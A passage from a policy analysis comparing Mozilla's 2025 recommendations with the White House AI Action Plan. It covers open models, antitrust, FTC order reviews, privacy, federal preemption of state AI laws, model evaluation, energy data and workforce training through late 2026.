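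It also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This resembles the monitoring that NTIA had recommended, which Mozilla left out of its summary. The plan contains no procedure for how the government would respond if CAISI found that an open model was dangerous.

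Under the Action Plan, CAISI would check Chinese open models for censorship, propaganda and hidden security flaws. Lambert inferred that an immediate ban on Qwen or DeepSeek was unlikely.

### Did Mozilla influence the plan?

Several other groups had asked for much the same. The AI Alliance (2025) wanted the administration to make NAIRR permanent through legislation and to avoid export controls on open models. On procurement, it went further than Mozilla's summary, asking for guidelines that prioritise open models whenever feasible. The Open Source Initiative wanted the plan to encourage open-source AI in the public and private sectors. In its *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, called for public research infrastructure and broad access to computing.

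The evidence of influence would be much stronger if the White House had adopted a request that only Mozilla made, but there is no obvious example. The White House did not take up Mozilla's idea of Public AI, or its hope that state and local governments would use open models. The most original of the five actions, the market for computing power, does not appear in Mozilla's summary. Some respondents also had other ways to reach officials. Lambert, who helped write Ai2's submission, reported having private discussions with White House staff.

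Officials also had their own reasons. In February 2025, a month before Mozilla filed its submission, Vice President JD Vance argued in a speech in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The White House quoted the speech in the plan's introduction.

Competition with China is probably the main reason the Action Plan supported open models, although it could also have led the administration to restrict them. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. Chinese researchers had reportedly used Llama to develop military applications. But officials were also disturbed that American startups were using DeepSeek's open model, and restricting American open models would have left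 those startups with even fewer alternatives.

This would explain the section even if Mozilla had no influence on it. At most, Mozilla probably added to a large body of similar advice, which may have made officials more confident in a policy they already had reason to adopt.

### Mozilla's appeal to other governments

Surman later argued, at the Web Summit in Portugal in November 2025, that the important work on AI was in industrial policy, according to RTTNews. In a June essay for Fortune, *meet the open source ‘rebel alliance’*, Surman (2026) called for a coalition of "middle-power" countries to build open-source AI outside Silicon Valley and China's labs. He cited the US government's recent decision to suspend access to Mythos, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. The decision had unnerved governments and companies that feared losing access to technology they used.

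This is in tension with Mozilla's March 2025 advice to the White House, which recommended open models as a way to get the rest of the world building on American AI. Surman was now recommending them as a way for other countries to depend less on a few American companies. The same model can do both, since a foreign firm can adopt American weights and keep using them whatever Washington decides. But an American official who wants leverage over allies will see the second argument as a reason to be wary of the first.

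Surman had found some governments more willing to act. He reported that Canada had made open-source AI a priority in its national strategy and that Britain had announced a fund for people building it. The European Union had committed to procurement guidelines that favour open source, much as he had proposed for the United States in 2023.

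## What did the Action Plan do about competition, privacy, regulation, energy data and training?

The White House proposed most of what Mozilla had asked for on training. It planned a bigger grid but did not ask for the energy data Mozilla wanted, and it offered almost nothing on competition or consumer privacy. On regulation, it did the opposite of what Mozilla wanted, which led to a dispute with the states that was still unresolved in December 2026.

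### Competition

The Action Plan contains no antitrust measures, and the word "antitrust" does not appear in it. The White House wrote about competition mainly as a contest between countries. It mentioned monopolies only once, writing that America and its allies have "near-monopolies" on many parts of the chipmaking process, an advantage it wanted to protect.

The plan comes closest to Mozilla's worry about concentration with Vice President Vance's remark that heavy regulation benefits incumbents. The reasoning is that compliance costs are often fixed. If a law makes every AI company pay $500,000 a year for an audit, that is 10% of revenue for a startup earning $5 million and 0.001% for a company earning $50 billion. Badly designed rules do have this problem, although legislators can exempt small companies. But regulation explains little of the concentration in AI in 2025, when a few companies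 already dominated and there were hardly any federal rules specific to AI.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argued the opposite in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), saying that concentration in AI "hurts innovation far more than regulation does". It reported that Google, Amazon and Microsoft held two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for the chips AI mostly runs on. It said the biggest companies weaken potential rivals by buying them, hiring away their staff or forming partnerships that work like mergers.

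The institute wanted the government to block such deals and, where it found monopolistic behaviour, to make companies sell businesses that cause serious conflicts of interest, such as cloud computing. It also wanted cloud computing regulated as a public utility, which would require cloud companies to offer outside AI developers fair access and prices, and bar them from favouring their own services.

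Large market shares don't prove that these companies have slowed innovation, and the institute cited no study for its claim that dominant companies innovate less than startups. Utility regulation might also discourage companies from building data centres. But the institute explains the market for leading models better than Vance does, because computing power costs a new developer far more than compliance. For a small company selling an app built on someone else's model, compliance may well matter more.

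Antitrust enforcement continued outside the plan. As Mozilla had hoped, the judge in the Google search case declined in September 2025 to ban Google's payments to browser developers, but the ruling barred exclusive deals, including for Google's Gemini AI app. Two months later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its case to break up Meta. Both cases date from Trump's first term, so the administration was not hostile to antitrust in general, though it left antitrust out of its AI strategy.

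### The review of FTC cases

The FTC enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, often through consent orders, in which a company accepts restrictions to settle a case. The White House called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

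On 22 December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* calls this the agency's first action to implement the plan. In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, because the tool could write product reviews and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering AI services for writing reviews.

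Only two of the FTC's five seats were filled by then, both by Republicans. The two commissioners concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. A supplier can be liable if it produces deceptive marketing material for others to use, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The complaint showed none of these, and it did not allege that anyone had published a fake review.

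The plan was probably more an opportunity for this decision than its cause. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had made the same argument in a dissent in September 2024, before Trump returned to office.

The reasoning also resembles Mozilla's on open models, since both want the government to pursue people who misuse a tool rather than restrict the tool itself. If the FTC held toolmakers responsible for every possible misuse, anyone who publishes model weights would be at risk. But Mozilla had also asked for regulators with more funding and power, whereas the White House asked the FTC to look only for cases where it had done too much.

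### Privacy

The Action Plan mentioned privacy in a few places, nearly all about data the government holds or AI it uses. It called for America to build the world's largest scientific datasets while protecting privacy and confidentiality. The White House also told OMB to issue regulations, required by a 2018 law, that would give statistical agencies easier access to federal data while protecting confidential records. Agencies choosing a model from the proposed procurement toolbox would have to comply with privacy law.

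The Action Plan's most practical proposal was to set up secure computing environments at NSF and the Department of Energy. A researcher testing a model on confidential health records, for instance, would log in to a government system and run the analysis there. The records would stay where they are, and staff could check the results before releasing them. These environments have something in common with the privacy-enhancing technologies that Mozilla wanted the government to fund, but the White House proposed no research programme for those technologies.

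None of this restrains a company that collects personal data for its own models. Suppose a fitness app sells its users' location histories to a data broker, and an AI developer buys them for training. The plan gives those users no right to object or to have the data deleted. The privacy law Mozilla wanted would probably have applied to all three companies.

Congress had already failed twice to pass such a law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House. In 2024 the committee's leaders cancelled a session on its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. Members disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue and whether the federal law should override stronger state laws. Congress does not seem to have passed a general privacy law since. About twenty states have one, so Americans' privacy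 rights depend largely on where they live.

### Federal rules

Mozilla had told OSTP that AI needed well-designed regulation. The White House listed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" first among the Action Plan's policies, and wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". It told OMB to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. It also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI's risks.

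The Action Plan directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hindered AI, and OSTP did so in September 2025. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more moderate than the plan and similar to Mozilla's position. OSTP wrote that the benefits of AI could not come "through complete de-regulation", and argued that suitable rules build public trust, which speeds up adoption.

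OSTP mainly complained that many rules were written for work done by humans, or for products that stay the same after approval. For example, a regulator may approve a medical device once, while the developer of an AI diagnostic tool keeps updating it. OSTP suggested waivers or pilot programmes where a rule's purpose could still be met, and new legislation where it could not. All six of its questions were about obstacles to AI, and none covered missing protections.

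### State laws

Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In the plan, the White House instead told OMB to work with agencies so that they considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funds, though it also wrote that the government should not interfere with "prudent laws".

Trump went much further in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose their non-deployment funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme. Those funds are the money left over after states have paid for new networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband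 funds still on hold* (2026) puts the delayed funds at about $20 billion.

The legal basis for this is doubtful. According to Lawfare, the administration's implicit theory is that NTIA, which runs the programme, may consider a state's AI policy when deciding whether its spending plans are in the public interest. But Congress created the programme in 2021 to pay for broadband, and courts generally expect Congress to state clearly any conditions on grants to states. Trump's order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows.

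The threat had some effect before anyone knew which laws it covered. Some Missouri legislators hesitated over an AI bill because the state might lose $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Louisiana halted its AI bills after a similar warning, before NTIA had issued its definition of an "onerous" law, which was expected in March (longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026)).

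Other states kept regulating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June. S&P Global counted 145 AI-related state laws enacted in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Most of those presumably came before the order, so the count is weak evidence of whether the order worked.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that relies mainly on notifying people. The original act would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it, but no court had ruled before the state replaced it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

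EPIC opposed each federal move against state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. After the December order, the main proposals were these:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Set a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation to Congress |
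| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Treat state laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, House | Limit new state rules for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Bill under revision |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Draft |

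EPIC argued that neither the president nor the FTC had the authority to override state law. EPIC is clearly right about the president, who cannot repeal a state law by executive order. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation that Congress has authorised, but a policy statement has much less legal force.

Industry's best argument for a single national law is that companies cannot easily follow fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules could cost small businesses the most and drive some services out of certain states. EPIC's Alan Butler replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

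Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed something similar, known as floor preemption, in November 2026. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could require a report within 5 days but could not allow 30. This would protect people better than a uniform limit, but companies would still have to keep track of stricter state rules.

Mozilla wanted strong federal rules, so some of these bills are closer to its position than the Action Plan is. The Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) could also conflict with Mozilla's position, because a power to block models might stop developers from publishing open ones. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law, but it had not done so by December.

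### Evaluating AI systems

The plan comes closest to Mozilla's position on accountability in its sections on research and testing. The White House wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It proposed that DARPA, the defence research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), control and resistance to attack. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

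NIST would publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems, including whether they comply with existing law. For example, a banking regulator could check whether a lending model complies with existing discrimination law by giving it thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race and seeing whether its decisions change.

This would partly address Mozilla's complaint that outsiders have little insight into closed models. The White House did not propose requiring companies to give independent researchers access or to publish their own test results. It also justified the interpretability research mainly on defence and national security grounds, so the results may not help someone whose loan application a model has rejected.

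In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The task force is closer to Mozilla's idea of targeting particular harms, provided the department brings cases.

### Energy data

The White House wanted to keep existing power stations open, carry more electricity on existing lines and connect new sources faster, including geothermal and nuclear power. It also proposed exempting some data centre work from detailed environmental review and making federal land available. But it did not ask companies to report how much energy their AI uses, and it gave no task to the Energy Information Administration, which collects the government's energy statistics.

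Some of the plan's proposals would work better with energy data. The White House wanted large electricity users to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain, and investment in power generation to reflect what the system needs. Both depend on forecasts of data centres' demand, which are very uncertain. In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of America's electricity by 2028.

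Developers may approach several utilities before choosing a site. If a company planning one data centre asks three utilities for 300 megawatts each, their forecasts may add up to 900 megawatts of new demand when the company needs only 300. Utilities that build for all of it will probably pass the cost on to their customers. Mozilla had wanted better data to avoid this.

Companies could reasonably object that detailed figures would reveal their plans to competitors, so the government could collect the figures confidentially and publish only regional totals. Since Mozilla had asked officials to work with industry, even a voluntary scheme would have partly met its request.

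### Training

Training is the closest match of the five, and here the White House was more specific than Mozilla.

| Mozilla's request | Nearest proposals in the plan |
|---|---|
| Community colleges | Partnerships with the Department of Energy to train new and existing workers |
| Public universities | Research training at national laboratories, and AI hubs at Senior Military Colleges |
| Apprenticeships | More registered apprenticeships in jobs needed for AI infrastructure |
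| Retraining | Labor Department funds for people who lose their jobs to AI, and training for those at risk |

Mozilla's submission and the Action Plan focused on training somewhat different workers. Mozilla's example was a partnership between a university and the army's cyber command, while much of the plan's training was for electricians, air-conditioning technicians and others who build and run data centres. Part of the plan's approach to training was already policy, because Trump had signed orders on AI education and the skilled trades in April 2025.

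The White House also wanted the Treasury to clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free. When an employer reimburses a worker in the 22% bracket for a $2,000 course, the worker owes $440 in federal income tax if the payment counts as wages and nothing if it is exempt. This helps only people whose employers are willing to pay, so it doesn't help those who have already lost their jobs.

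The plan relied on existing programmes to retrain workers. The Labor Department was to fund rapid retraining from "available" discretionary money "where appropriate", and states were to test new approaches under existing laws. A new research hub would study AI's effects on jobs and wages, which could show where retraining was most needed.

Mozilla had asked for investment, but the plan provided no new money for training. In May 2025 the White House had asked Congress to merge many federal job-training programmes into a single grant to the states and to cut the programmes' funding by about $1.6 billion.
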